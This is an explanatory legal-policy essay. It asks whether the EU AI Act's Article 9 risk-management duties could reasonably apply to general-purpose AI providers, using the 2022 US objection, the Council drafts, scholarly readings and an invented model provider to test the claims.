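# Risk-Management Duties for General-Purpose AI Providers under the EU AI Act: Are They Too Burdensome or Technically Impossible?

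## The AI Act, general-purpose AI and the duty to manage risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices and puts detailed duties on companies that sell AI for sensitive uses such as hiring or policing. One of these duties is risk management, which requires the company to look for ways its system could hurt people, reduce the danger, and keep checking for as long as the system is in use. While the law was still a draft, EU governments proposed extending this duty to general-purpose AI, which can do many different jobs, like the models behind chatbots. In October 2022 the US government objected that this would be very burdensome and in some cases impossible. To judge that objection, one has to know what the duty requires and what kind of product its drafters had in mind.

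The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws like the AI Act. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states sit, each work out a position, and negotiators from all three institutions then agree on a common text. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by the American law professors Kaminski and Selbst, reports that this took three years for the AI Act.

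### A law about uses

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (April 2021) classified AI systems as high-risk based on their "intended purpose". The Commission explained that a system's function alone does not determine whether it is high-risk. For example, software that sorts documents is high-risk when it sorts job applications but not when it sorts recipes.

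The Commission took this approach from product safety law, the EU rules for products such as toys, machinery and medical devices. A toy maker knows what its product is for, so it can consider what a three-year-old might do with it, test for that, and put a warning on the box. The Commission described the requirements as already state of the art "for many diligent operators", and said that more than 350 organisations had piloted the ethics guidelines behind them. That was some evidence that the rules were workable, though for products whose makers knew how they would be used.

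A general-purpose product has no single use to classify. Slovenia, which chaired the Council's work in late 2021, addressed this in a compromise text of 29 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Under that text, general-purpose AI systems had no intended purpose in the law's sense, so selling one would trigger none of the law's requirements. Anyone who marketed such a system under their own name for a particular purpose, or built it into a regulated product, would become the provider and take on the duties. The original developer would only have to cooperate "as appropriate".

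France and then the Czech Republic, which chaired the Council during 2022, replaced that solution with proposals to apply the risk-management duty to general-purpose systems. Articles 4a to 4c of the Czech version left it to the Commission to adapt the details later. Kaminski and Selbst also see the mismatch in the finished Act, because its core is a product safety regime and the provisions on general-purpose AI, which were added later in the drafting, depart from it.

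### Who is who

The Act assigns duties according to the terms it defines. This table condenses the legal definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, except for "high-risk AI system", which the Act defines through lists of uses and products.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI (GPAI) model | A model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products | The language model behind a chatbot |
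| GPAI system | An AI system that rests on a GPAI model and can serve a variety of purposes | ChatGPT, with its chat window and account settings |
| Provider | Whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, for money or free | OpenAI, for ChatGPT |
| Downstream provider | Whoever provides an AI system with a model built into it, often another company's | A small firm whose CV-screening tool runs on a bought-in model |
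| Deployer | A person or body that uses an AI system professionally | A supermarket chain that screens applicants with the tool |
| High-risk AI system | A system for a use the Act lists as sensitive, or a safety part of a regulated product | The CV-screening tool |
| Intended purpose | The use the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents | "Ranks applicants for shop-floor jobs", on the tool's sales page |

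Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*, a guide from New Zealand's innovation agency, defines a system as a model plus other components, such as hardware, software and a user interface. The 2022 drafts regulated general-purpose systems, defined so loosely that a program for speech recognition or translation could qualify. The final Act applies its main general-purpose duties to models, and a model must have "significant generality" to qualify. The law therefore covers a different group of companies than the 2022 drafts would have.

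The provider writes the "intended purpose" of its own system. This causes little trouble for a CV screener, since nobody can sell one without saying what it is for, but the intended purpose of a chatbot is still in dispute. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* sets out a reading on which intending a use differs from merely failing to prevent it, so most of the responsibility would pass to the deployer. Regulators might answer that a provider whose acceptable-use policy covers a high-risk application has accepted that application as a function of its product. The 2026 amendments did not settle the dispute. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the definitions of provider, deployer and intended purpose unchanged.

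### The Article 9 cycle

The risk-management duty is in Article 9. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) seems to be the first close legal reading of it. The paper is based on the 2021 draft and the changes proposed at the time, so some paragraph numbers have moved since, but the steps are much the same. Schuett describes Article 9 as a backup, covering the risk that remains after providers of high-risk systems have met the requirements in other articles on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Schuett found Article 9's requirements "fairly vague" and knew of no significant public debate about them. The paper does call the treatment of general-purpose AI highly disputed, so the disagreement was over whom the article should cover.

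The current text of Article 9(1), on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system. Schuett reads this as requiring written policies and procedures that the responsible managers have approved and that staff understand and follow. The rest of the article describes what the risk management system has to achieve.

The provider must first identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when the product is used for its intended purpose. Schuett would call a risk known if the harm has happened before or is certain to happen, and would expect the provider to know what it could have found out with reasonable effort. An entry in a public database of AI incidents would therefore be enough to make a risk known. A foreseeable risk has not yet occurred but can already be identified.

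The article does not say when a firm may stop looking for risks. Schuett sees a trade-off between telling firms when they may stop and preventing a firm that has done great harm from escaping responsibility by claiming that nobody could have foreseen it. He suggests a rule of thumb that firms should search harder the worse the possible harm. It would then be extremely difficult for a provider to argue that a catastrophe was unforeseeable. This is one scholar's proposal and is not in the Act, but some such rule seems necessary if the first step is ever to end.

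The provider must next estimate the probability and severity of harm, which the Act combines in its definition of risk. The estimate must also cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour could lead to. Article 9 prescribes no method, but Schuett points to existing techniques such as Bayesian networks, which combine the probabilities of linked events. At this stage, the provider can leave out uses that are neither intended nor foreseeable. Schuett's explanation is that providers should answer only for risks they can control. Such uses may still matter once the product is on sale, when the provider must evaluate any further risks that its monitoring data reveal.

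The provider then adopts measures in a fixed order of preference. First, it eliminates or reduces risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Next, it adds controls, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate. Finally, it gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Schuett gives the example of a language model that produces toxic text. The provider can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on selected examples, and filter its output if that is not enough. The Act is a little unclear about whether the measures must address misuse, because paragraph 2 ties them to risks from intended use, while paragraph 5 refers to all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated.

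Article 9 then requires both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable, but it does not define "acceptable". Schuett borrows a definition from an international safety standard, the level of risk that people accept in a given context under society's current values. He concedes that this leaves difficult questions open, such as how fair a system must be and what to do if making it fairer reduces privacy. Until official technical standards settle these questions, providers have to decide for themselves. If no measure reduces the risk to an acceptable level, Schuett concludes that development and deployment must stop. Article 9 does not say this explicitly, but it is hard to see what other purpose the acceptability test could serve.

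Alongside these steps, the provider must test the product during development as appropriate, and in any case before it goes on the market. It must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are set in advance and suit the intended purpose. One reason to test for that purpose is that AI systems often do worse when conditions in the field differ from those in their training data.

The cycle then repeats throughout the system's life. Schuett thinks providers should complete at least two full rounds, one during development and one before deployment.

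### The cycle on a CV-screening tool

Suppose a small firm sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants for shop-floor jobs in supermarkets. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, so the firm owes the whole cycle. (The details here are invented.)

It can start with a short list of things that go wrong in hiring. The tool might rank women lower because most past managers hired men. It might also mark people down for a career gap or misread a foreign diploma. Foreseeable misuse isn't hard to think of either. A busy store manager might reject everyone below tenth place without opening their CVs, or head office might use the tool on existing staff to decide whom to lay off.

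To estimate these risks, the firm takes a few thousand old applications and compares how often the tool shortlists men and women with similar experience. It sets a pass mark before running the test, for example that the rate for women must be at least nine-tenths of the rate for men. The tool fails, so the firm removes the details that reveal an applicant's sex, retrains the tool and tests it again. It also adds a control that sends unusual CVs to a human reader, and writes a page for recruiters on the limits of the ranking. A small gap remains. The firm decides it can defend that gap, records the decision and starts selling the tool. Six months later, the supermarkets' figures show that the tool ranks applicants over fifty too low, which nobody had checked, and the firm repeats the process.

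These steps are difficult, and a firm could do them badly, but it can use the tool's purpose as a guide at each one. The purpose helps it identify the people who could be harmed, the harm to measure, the old data to measure it on and the recruiter who needs instructions. Article 9 uses the phrase "intended purpose" five times, including in the provisions on identifying risks, estimating them and testing.

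The company that trained the language model inside the tool, by contrast, has no applicant pool or shortlist, and it may not know that the screening firm exists. It could test its model on made-up CVs, loan files, exam essays and questions about medication, and still not cover everything customers do with it. The dispute of 2022 was largely about how many of these uses a legal duty can reasonably cover.

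### Dates, and what binds providers now

The later dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The description of the Council's position comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*.

- 21 April 2021: the Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 6 December 2022: the Council adopts its position, with a new title on AI that can serve many purposes.
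- June 2023: the Parliament adopts its position.
- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of GPAI model providers begin to apply.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's AI Office, which supervises those providers, can begin to enforce them.

Article 9, which applies to high-risk systems, takes effect later. It was due to apply to most of them in August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force days before that date and postponed it. As the National Law Review reported, stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education and credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027. AI inside regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028.

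A separate set of rules binds GPAI providers today, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) summarises them. Every provider of a GPAI model must document certain information for authorities and for the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, those that may pose "systemic risk", have further duties that are closer to risk management. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, they must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the European Commission, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Article 9 does not apply to a model as such, so a GPAI provider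 will have to carry out the full risk-management cycle only if it also puts its name to a high-risk system, and not before December 2027.

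## The 2022 objection and what it asserts

In 2022, EU governments were drafting much wider rules for general-purpose AI than the ones that bind providers today. Their drafts extended Article 9 to any general-purpose system that could be used for a high-risk purpose, even if the provider did not sell it for that purpose. The US government objected in a non-paper, an unofficial diplomatic document. According to Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* (2022), it sent the non-paper to selected officials in some EU capitals and at the European Commission. Much of the document repeated feedback that EU lawmakers had received in March.

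### The American text

The U.S. Government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* covers the whole draft Act, from the definition of AI to labels on deepfakes. In a short passage on general-purpose AI, the government wrote that making every provider meet the risk-management duties "would be very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible".

The government gave two reasons. A provider "may have limited visibility" of what others later do with its system, and it may not know the context in which they use it. Because the Article 9 cycle repeats, the provider would need this missing information again in every round. The government also complained that the draft imposed the duty without considering "the specific provider's level of control" over high-risk uses. It offered no cost estimate and no example of a case where compliance would be impossible.

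It proposed separating the responsibilities and liability of the "original manufacturer" from those of customers who use the product to develop, train and deploy high-risk AI. It did not specify what duties the manufacturer should still have.

### What Articles 4a to 4c required

The French presidency wrote Articles 4a to 4c in May 2022 to replace Slovenia's near-exemption for general-purpose systems. In the Council of the European Union's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), it said it aimed to divide responsibilities fairly along the value chain, meaning the companies between a model's training and its final use. The Czech presidency took over these articles in July, in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022).

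An invented company, Marlow, helps to show what they would have meant. It has 400 employees and one product, a large language model. Most customers pay to use the model through an API, which passes their text to Marlow's computers and returns the answer. Marlow also lets anyone download the model and run it on their own machines. A recruitment agency uses the API to rank job applicants. A hospital has downloaded the model and trained it further on its own records so that it can suggest diagnoses from doctors' notes. A criminal has downloaded it, removed the safeguards, and uses it to write scam messages to pensioners.

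Article 4b covered every general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Marlow's model would have qualified even before the agency signed up, because people can use it to rank job applicants. Marlow would have had to run the Article 9 risk-management cycle and meet further requirements on data, documentation, instructions and accuracy, taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art. Under Article 4a, the hospital's further training of the model would not have changed Marlow's obligations.

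The draft still treated general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, although Article 9 relies on one. Article 4b(6) therefore required providers to read "intended purpose" as the "possible use" of their system for high-risk ends. Much of the American objection is to this rule. A firm that sells a CV-screening tool has to examine only the use it chose, but Marlow would have had to examine hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, policing and everything else on the high-risk list, as well as AI inside regulated products. That is a lot of work, but the list is finite and leaves out most of what people ask a chatbot to do. Scam messages are not on it, so Marlow would have had to consider the criminal only as a case of misuse.

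Article 4c exempted a provider from Article 4b if it explicitly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions or accompanying information. The provider had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". If the provider later learned of misuse on the market, it had to take measures to prevent further misuse.

How useful this exception was depends on what counts as a sufficient reason, which the draft left unclear. If it is enough to know that some people ignore terms of use, as every provider does, hardly any provider could have used the exception. If the provider must know of particular misuse, Marlow could have relied on the exception until the first reports came in. Either way, Marlow would have had to turn away the agency and the hospital, which are paying or prospective customers.

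The French text also had a simpler exemption, which freed micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from Article 4b altogether. The Czech presidency kept it in September. With 400 employees, Marlow is too big to qualify. The American sentence is about "all general purpose AI providers", but the draft never covered all of them.

### A draft that had already changed

The Czech presidency issued its third version in two parts. The first left Articles 4a and 4b unchanged. The second, dated 23 September, rewrote Article 4b (Council of the European Union, *Third Presidency compromise text*, 2022). The American officials seem to have worked from the first part only, since they urged the Czechs to reconsider the allocation of responsibilities "when modifying these articles" in the second. They also objected to "digital sovereignty" in the article on technical standards, a phrase that the 23 September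 text had already replaced. The non-paper is dated October 2022, so the text it mainly objected to was already out of date.

Under the new version, the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly, but only once the Commission had adopted an implementing act, a detailed rule it makes under powers given by a law. The Commission would have 18 months from the Act's entry into force to adopt it. The implementing act would have to "specify and adapt" the requirements in light of the systems' characteristics, "technical feasibility", and market and technological developments. The Czech presidency explained that a detailed impact assessment would precede the implementing act.

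On 19 October, the Council of the European Union's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022) added the "specificities of the AI value chain" to that list. This comes close to the American point about control, but it may not have been a response to Washington. Belgium had already backed a Danish proposal with similar wording elsewhere in the same article, in the Council of the European Union's *BE comments on 2nd part of 3rd compromise proposal* (2022) of 10 October. According to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*, ministers adopted the general-purpose provisions in December as they had stood since late September, which is right in substance apart from the October addition.

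The claim of impossibility largely fails against a draft that had already promised to adapt the requirements. Nobody could show that requirements were impossible before the Commission had written them, and a Commission that took technical feasibility seriously could have adapted any that Marlow was unable to meet.

Part of the objection still holds, though. An implementing act can specify how a law applies but cannot amend it, so the Commission probably could not have exempted Marlow entirely from identifying risks. The September text also started from a longer list of requirements, because it referred to the whole chapter on high-risk systems, which includes human oversight and logging, while the July version had picked out particular articles.

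The point about visibility holds up best. Article 4b(2) required providers of general-purpose systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which the draft defined as proactively collecting and reviewing experience from the use of a system. The September text did not mention any adaptation of that duty. Marlow cannot see what the hospital does with a downloaded copy on its own servers, so it would have had to rely on what the hospital chose to report.

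### Who agreed, who did not, and why

Industry groups were already objecting to the September version. On 27 September, BSA (2022), a lobby group for software companies, led ten associations that urged the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. They argued that many uses carry little risk and that the Czech proposal would "severely impact" open-source development in Europe, as Bordelon (2022) reported in *Tech Lobby Urges EU to Avoid Regs on "General AI"*. These are reasons to think the duty unnecessary or harmful, but they do not show that providers would be unable to perform it.

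Before the Council's vote in December, BusinessEurope (2022), which represents European employers, similarly objected that broad regulation of general-purpose systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach" and would cut Europe off from products that use such systems in high-risk areas. It asked for an impact assessment of how to divide responsibilities fairly.

The German digital industry association Bitkom has more than 2,000 members, including, by its own account, nearly all the global players. Its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022) opposed leaving such a central question to implementing acts, which were meant to answer the feasibility problem, given what was at stake for companies. The complaint is fair, because a company cannot budget for requirements that do not exist yet. To satisfy everyone, drafters would have needed a duty flexible enough to be feasible and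 fixed enough to plan for.

Bitkom also proposed amendments that would have assigned each requirement to the company best placed to control the risk, by contract if necessary. They would have denied the Article 4c exception only to suppliers that promote their product for high-risk uses. Marlow could then have known about the recruitment agency and still kept its exception, as long as its advertising never mentioned hiring.

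Allied for Startups' *AI Act & startups* (2022) also criticised the Czech text for covering very broadly defined tools and making them meet most of the Act's requirements before they reached the market. The draft exempted small providers, so start-ups were probably more worried about effects reaching them through the companies whose models they build on.

The lobbying continued in 2023, while the Parliament was preparing its position. Agence Europe's *Fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament not to deviate* reports that a group including European carmakers and retailers asked that any new requirement take account of "technical feasibility" and of firms' ability to comply. Many of those companies buy AI rather than make it. Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023) reports that in September, during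 negotiations between the institutions, about fifteen associations asked lawmakers to concentrate on high-risk uses and spare the "building blocks".

The best-known version of the claim came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in May 2023. Malay Mail (2023) quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI would try to comply but would otherwise "cease operating" in the EU, because there were "technical limits to what's possible". Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, replied that lawmakers would not be "blackmailed", according to The Decoder's *AI overregulation OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees EU exit an option* (2023). DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reported that, two days after his original remark, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave. His retreat is much weaker evidence about the technical limits than about the threat,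 because a company may stay in a market of hundreds of millions of people while doubting that it can meet every rule there.

Other governments wanted the law to cover general-purpose providers. Belgium and Denmark thought the September draft too loose in places. Belgium asked for binding rules on what providers must tell the companies that build on their systems, whereas the draft only allowed the Commission to make such rules. It also wanted providers to register general-purpose systems in an EU database. A company further down the chain could then rely on the original provider's conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law, without repeating it from scratch. The Parliament later also proposed duties for makers of large models. In a note for the negotiations that followed, the Council of the European Union described both institutions' aim as a fairer distribution of responsibilities.

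Washington and European governments each had something to gain. Euractiv named Microsoft and IBM among the leading providers, so the duty would have fallen mainly on American companies. Washington objected again in 2025, that time to the Code of Practice for these providers. Europe had many more firms that build on general-purpose models than firms that train them, and those firms can avoid any work the original provider does. These interests don't settle whether the claim is true, and the legal scholars Hacker, Engel and Mauer also doubted that a provider could assess every high-risk use of its model.

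### Burdensome, difficult or impossible

The three descriptions in the American sentence make different claims and need different evidence, though the sentence presents them as steps on one scale. The table applies each description to Marlow.

| Description | What it claims | Example | What a drafter can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very burdensome | Marlow can comply, but the cost is out of proportion to the benefit | Testing the model for high-risk uses that no customer has | Narrow the duty or exempt some providers |
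| Technically difficult | Today's methods do not give reliable results | Estimating how often the model will suggest a wrong diagnosis in hospitals it was never tested in | Tie the duty to the state of the art |
| Impossible | Nothing Marlow does would achieve the result | Repairing the copy on the criminal's laptop | Change the duty or give it to someone else |

A claim that the duties are too burdensome needs figures for the cost and some estimate of the harm prevented. The cost alone is not enough, because society accepts very expensive safety work on aircraft and medicines. A claim that the duties are difficult to meet needs technical evidence and can go out of date as methods improve. A claim that they are impossible to meet "in some cases" does not depend on cost, and one clear case is enough to prove it.

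The word "impossible" covers several situations. One is a result that no one can achieve, such as guaranteeing that nobody will ever misuse a language model. No company or regulator can do this, so a law that demanded it would in effect ban the product.

Other results are impossible only if the provider works alone. Marlow cannot find out whether the agency's ranking treats older applicants fairly, because the agency holds the applications and the hiring results, and the agency cannot easily find out what was in Marlow's training data. Together they could assess the ranking reasonably well. Both reasons in the non-paper concern results of this kind, and they support a duty to cooperate at least as well as they support an exemption.

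A result may also be impossible only because no method exists yet. Safeguards that survive determined retraining of a downloaded model may be an example. Providers could not meet a duty to supply them today, but the duty might become reasonable later, which is an argument for rules that authorities can update.

Finally, a duty may be impossible only as worded. A provider cannot find every risk of a product, but it can look for the foreseeable ones. If a word such as "every" or "ensure" makes the duty impossible, the drafters can change the word and keep the duty.

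### The argument in steps

The non-paper moves from its complaint to its remedy in a few sentences. Written out in full, the argument needs these premises:

1. Articles 4a to 4c would make a provider run the Article 9 cycle for every high-risk use to which others might put its system.
2. To run the cycle properly, a company must know who uses the system, for what purpose and in what setting.
3. Providers of general-purpose systems often lack this knowledge and cannot get it.
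4. Even with this knowledge, they could not reliably measure or reduce some of the risks with existing methods.
5. Where providers could comply, the cost would be out of proportion to the safety gained.
6. A law should not demand what a company cannot do, or can do only at a disproportionate cost.
7. The companies that build high-risk products on these systems have the knowledge and control that the original provider lacks.

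The conclusion is that the duty belongs to the companies in premise 7 and that the law should keep the original provider's responsibilities separate.

Premise 1 describes the July draft accurately, apart from the exemptions, but describes the September draft much less accurately. Premises 2 to 5 are factual claims. The U.S. Government asserted premise 3 without offering evidence and did not state premise 4, but without premise 4, "technically difficult" adds little to the complaint about visibility. Few people would dispute premise 6 as a principle, but it excuses a provider only from the part of a duty that the provider cannot reasonably perform.

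The premises are also too limited to support the conclusion. The government claimed impossibility only "in some cases" and wrote that suppliers "may" have limited visibility. If Marlow can see what the recruitment agency does through the API but not what the hospital does with its download, that is a reason to treat the two cases differently, not to release Marlow from its duties in both.

Premise 7 contains the remedy, and the non-paper makes it harder to satisfy. Article 4b(5) required providers to give companies further down the chain the information they needed to comply, while preserving trade secrets "as appropriate". The government wanted to remove that paragraph insofar as it forced providers to share confidential information, and it wanted payment for any disclosure. But the hospital cannot take over Marlow's share of the work if Marlow will not tell it how the model was trained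 and tested. The government asked to remove Article 4c on the same grounds, which is odd because that article requires no disclosure and was the large providers' only exemption from Article 4b.

Premise 7 fails completely for the criminal. He knows what he is using the model for, but he will not run a risk-management cycle. Marlow is the only company that could reduce the risk he poses before the model goes online.

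## Whether a provider can assess every possible use

The US government never explained in which cases compliance would be impossible. A few months later, three legal scholars at German universities offered a reason in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023): a general-purpose model has more possible uses than anyone can assess. They were criticizing the text that the Council had adopted in December 2022, and their argument is separate from the complaint about visibility. If they are right, Marlow could not have complied even if every customer had told it exactly what they were doing, because it would also have had to assess uses that no customer had thought of yet.

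### The argument from versatility

Hacker and his co-authors first argue that the provider of a versatile model cannot use the good-faith exemption in Article 4c, because it must know that somebody will probably put the model to at least one high-risk use. A language model can, for example, summarise or rate patient files, job applications, and applications for credit or insurance. In their view, only a provider that could verifiably rule out misuse by technical means would qualify for the exemption.

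Everyone else would have to complete the full Article 9 risk-management cycle. For each use on the high-risk lists, Marlow would have to identify the risks to health, safety and every fundamental right, find measures to address them, and test the model's accuracy, robustness and security.

Most of these deployments would not exist yet. The right safeguard for a hiring tool depends on who reads the ranking and what they do with it, so Marlow would have to imagine both an employer and the safeguards it would need. Many of the uses would never materialise because nobody would find them profitable or politically acceptable, and the work on them would be wasted. The scholars conclude that setting up such a risk management system "seems to border on the impossible".

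Hacker and colleagues hedge this claim and do not make it consistently. Elsewhere in the paper they call the testing "almost prohibitively costly" and "hardly feasible". In a summary for the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, they write only that covering every conceivable high-risk use "may be overly burdensome and unnecessary", not that it is impossible.

### How the task grows

Hiring includes more than one use. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), each use case on the Act's list combines a purpose, an AI capability, a deployer and the people affected. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

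An example with invented numbers shows how much work this could mean for Marlow. Suppose each of the eight areas contains three uses, for a total of 24, not counting regulated products such as medical devices. Suppose Marlow also considers health, safety and ten fundamental rights in ten settings, say five kinds of organisation, each with and without a person checking the output. That gives 24 × 12 × 10 = 2,880 combinations. At two working days each, and 220 working days a year, assessing them all would take about 26 person-years.

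A company with 400 employees could do that, though with difficulty. But a model may work worse in Maltese than in German, so Marlow might also want to cover all 24 official EU languages. The job would then take 628 person-years, or more than a year and a half of work for the entire staff, and Marlow would have to repeat at least some of it for the next version of the model.

| How Marlow divides the work (illustrative) | Uses | Interests | Settings | Combinations | Person-years |
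|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every listed use | 24 | 12 | 10 | 2,880 | 26 |
| Every listed use in every official language | 24 | 12 | 240 | 69,120 | 628 |
| Five typical tasks, the four interests most at stake, six sample settings | 5 | 4 | 6 | 120 | 1 |

The number of combinations grows so fast because its factors multiply. Each extra setting adds 288 combinations, whether or not Marlow has a customer there. The two-day figure also favors the scholars' argument, since a bias test is usually software, and a company that has written it once can run it in another language with much less work.

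A provider can assess every possible use of a model only if the uses are grouped into broad enough categories, and the law does not specify how broad these should be. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* points out that the Commission has presented no specific method for calculating risk at any point from its 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines. The argument that general-purpose models have too many uses to assess therefore depends on how much detail the duty requires, which drafters can choose.

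### Every use or every kind of use

Hacker and his co-authors quote the Council's wording, under which a provider had to identify the "known and foreseeable risks most likely to occur". They then say the provider must analyse every possible application in every high-risk case, which omits the limit to risks "most likely to occur". Article 4b(6) gives their reading some support because it referred to the "possible use" of a system, but a possible use can carry risks that are not among the most likely.

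They also mention the planned implementing act, but assess the duties as if the Commission would adapt none of them. In *The Council of the EU adopts an approach*, the law firm Allen & Overy described a narrower outcome, in which "some of the requirements" could apply to general-purpose AI in specific situations.

A provider can foresee a kind of use without listing every instance of it. A ladder maker can foresee that people will stand on the top step without listing everything they will be trying to reach. Similarly, Marlow can foresee that customers will use its model to rank applicants for things such as jobs, loans and university places. Under Schuett's rule of thumb, firms search harder the worse the possible harm, so Marlow would then look more closely at the kinds of use that could do the most harm.

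OpenAI was already grouping uses like this in 2022. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites OpenAI's usage guidelines for GPT-3, which banned applications that help decide who is eligible for "credit, employment, housing, or similar essential services". That one line covered a large share of the Act's high-risk list, and OpenAI did not have to study each lender and landlord to write it. However, a ban takes much less analysis than a set of safeguards.

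*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* traces the Act's own risk levels to an assessment that was also abstract. The legislature and the Commission put hiring tools on the list of high-risk uses without examining a particular employer. This weakens the objection that a hypothetical analysis is pointless, but it is weaker evidence that Marlow could choose good safeguards for an employer it has never dealt with.

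### When a provider excludes high-risk uses

Article 4c was dropped from the final Act, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) again address when an exclusion counts. Under this non-binding draft, the provider of a general-purpose system such as a chatbot is taken to intend high-risk uses if it presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes the banned uses.

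DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that having to rebut it "may set a high bar". BSA, the software lobby, complains in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that the relevant paragraphs "effectively eliminate the GPAI system category". It wants the company that chooses a high-risk use to be responsible for that use.

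The draft is nevertheless less strict on providers than the scholars' reading of Article 4c. A provider can apparently rely on an exclusion that it states clearly in all its materials, even if it can foresee that some people will ignore it, because the draft distinguishes foreseeable misuse from intended use.

If Marlow sold a chatbot, it could rule out using it for hiring and the other high-risk purposes in all its materials, from contracts to sales pitches. Otherwise, it might be responsible for all eight high-risk areas when Article 9 begins to apply to them in December 2027. The grid would then be a practical problem again, partly because of Marlow's own choice.

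### Letting some uses stand for others

Marlow could also shorten the list by grouping uses according to the model's task, such as ranking people, summarising a file about someone, explaining rules, flagging suspicious behaviour or helping to control equipment. Testing a few examples of each task would reduce the work from 26 person-years to about one, as the last row of the table shows.

Sampling works well when different uses fail for the same reason. If a model marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names in a hiring test, it may do the same to people applying for loans, because it learned the association in training. Marlow can therefore use a test on invented CVs to spot a possible problem in lending, even if it never tested the model on loan applications.

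Testing a model in one use is a poor guide to its failures in another when those failures depend on the setting. For example, "SOB" means shortness of breath in a doctor's notes, but testing the model on any number of job applications would not show whether it interprets the abbreviation correctly. Those tests also would not show how hospital staff respond to a wrong suggestion at the end of a night shift.

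Marlow can therefore use a sample to learn what tends to go wrong, but not to establish that the remaining risk in a particular hospital is acceptable. Article 9 requires that judgement, and someone can make it only by testing the actual product. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes a division of labour in which the model's provider checks the model and the application's provider checks the application. Chatbots remain difficult under this division because a chatbot's maker is also the provider of an application, and that application is very broad.

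### Assessing capabilities instead of uses

In a use assessment, a company estimates who could be hurt, how badly, and how likely that is. In a capability assessment, the company finds out what a model can do and how it tends to fail, whoever is using it.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that Marlow discovers its model drops the word "not" from one summary in every thousand. If the word is dropped from a birthday invitation asking guests not to bring presents, the guests bring presents. The recruitment agency puts 5,000 applications through the model, and five candidates who do not need a work permit appear to need one. The hospital processes 200,000 notes a year, so about 200 patients who do not have chest pain appear to have it.

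Marlow can use the same tests to find and reduce this flaw for all three, and a new customer adds no work. However, Marlow cannot tell from the tests how many of the 200 errors a doctor will catch. A capability assessment therefore avoids the multiplication in the grid but leaves out information needed to estimate harm.

A provider can assess help for attackers in the same way. Marlow can test whether its model writes persuasive scam messages, and it doesn't need to list every lie a scammer might tell. In Brookings' *Early thoughts on regulating generative AI like ChatGPT*, the policy researcher Engler separated malicious use from commercial use and thought it reasonable to require some risk management for both the largest models and the businesses that profit from them. One of his examples is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. Human reviewers identified violent and sexual images, and OpenAI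 used their work to build a filter that helped remove such images from the training data. A similar filter can check the images users upload and those the generator produces. Engler expected a combination of such measures to be moderately effective at best, because determined attackers would find ways around them.

Hacker and his co-authors accept part of this approach. They want non-discrimination rules to apply to a model's developer, including a version of the Act's requirements on training data, since bias is best treated at its source. A developer could comply without listing every use in which the bias might matter. The same reasoning seems to apply to other problems that recur across many uses, such as a model's tendency to invent facts or help with fraud.

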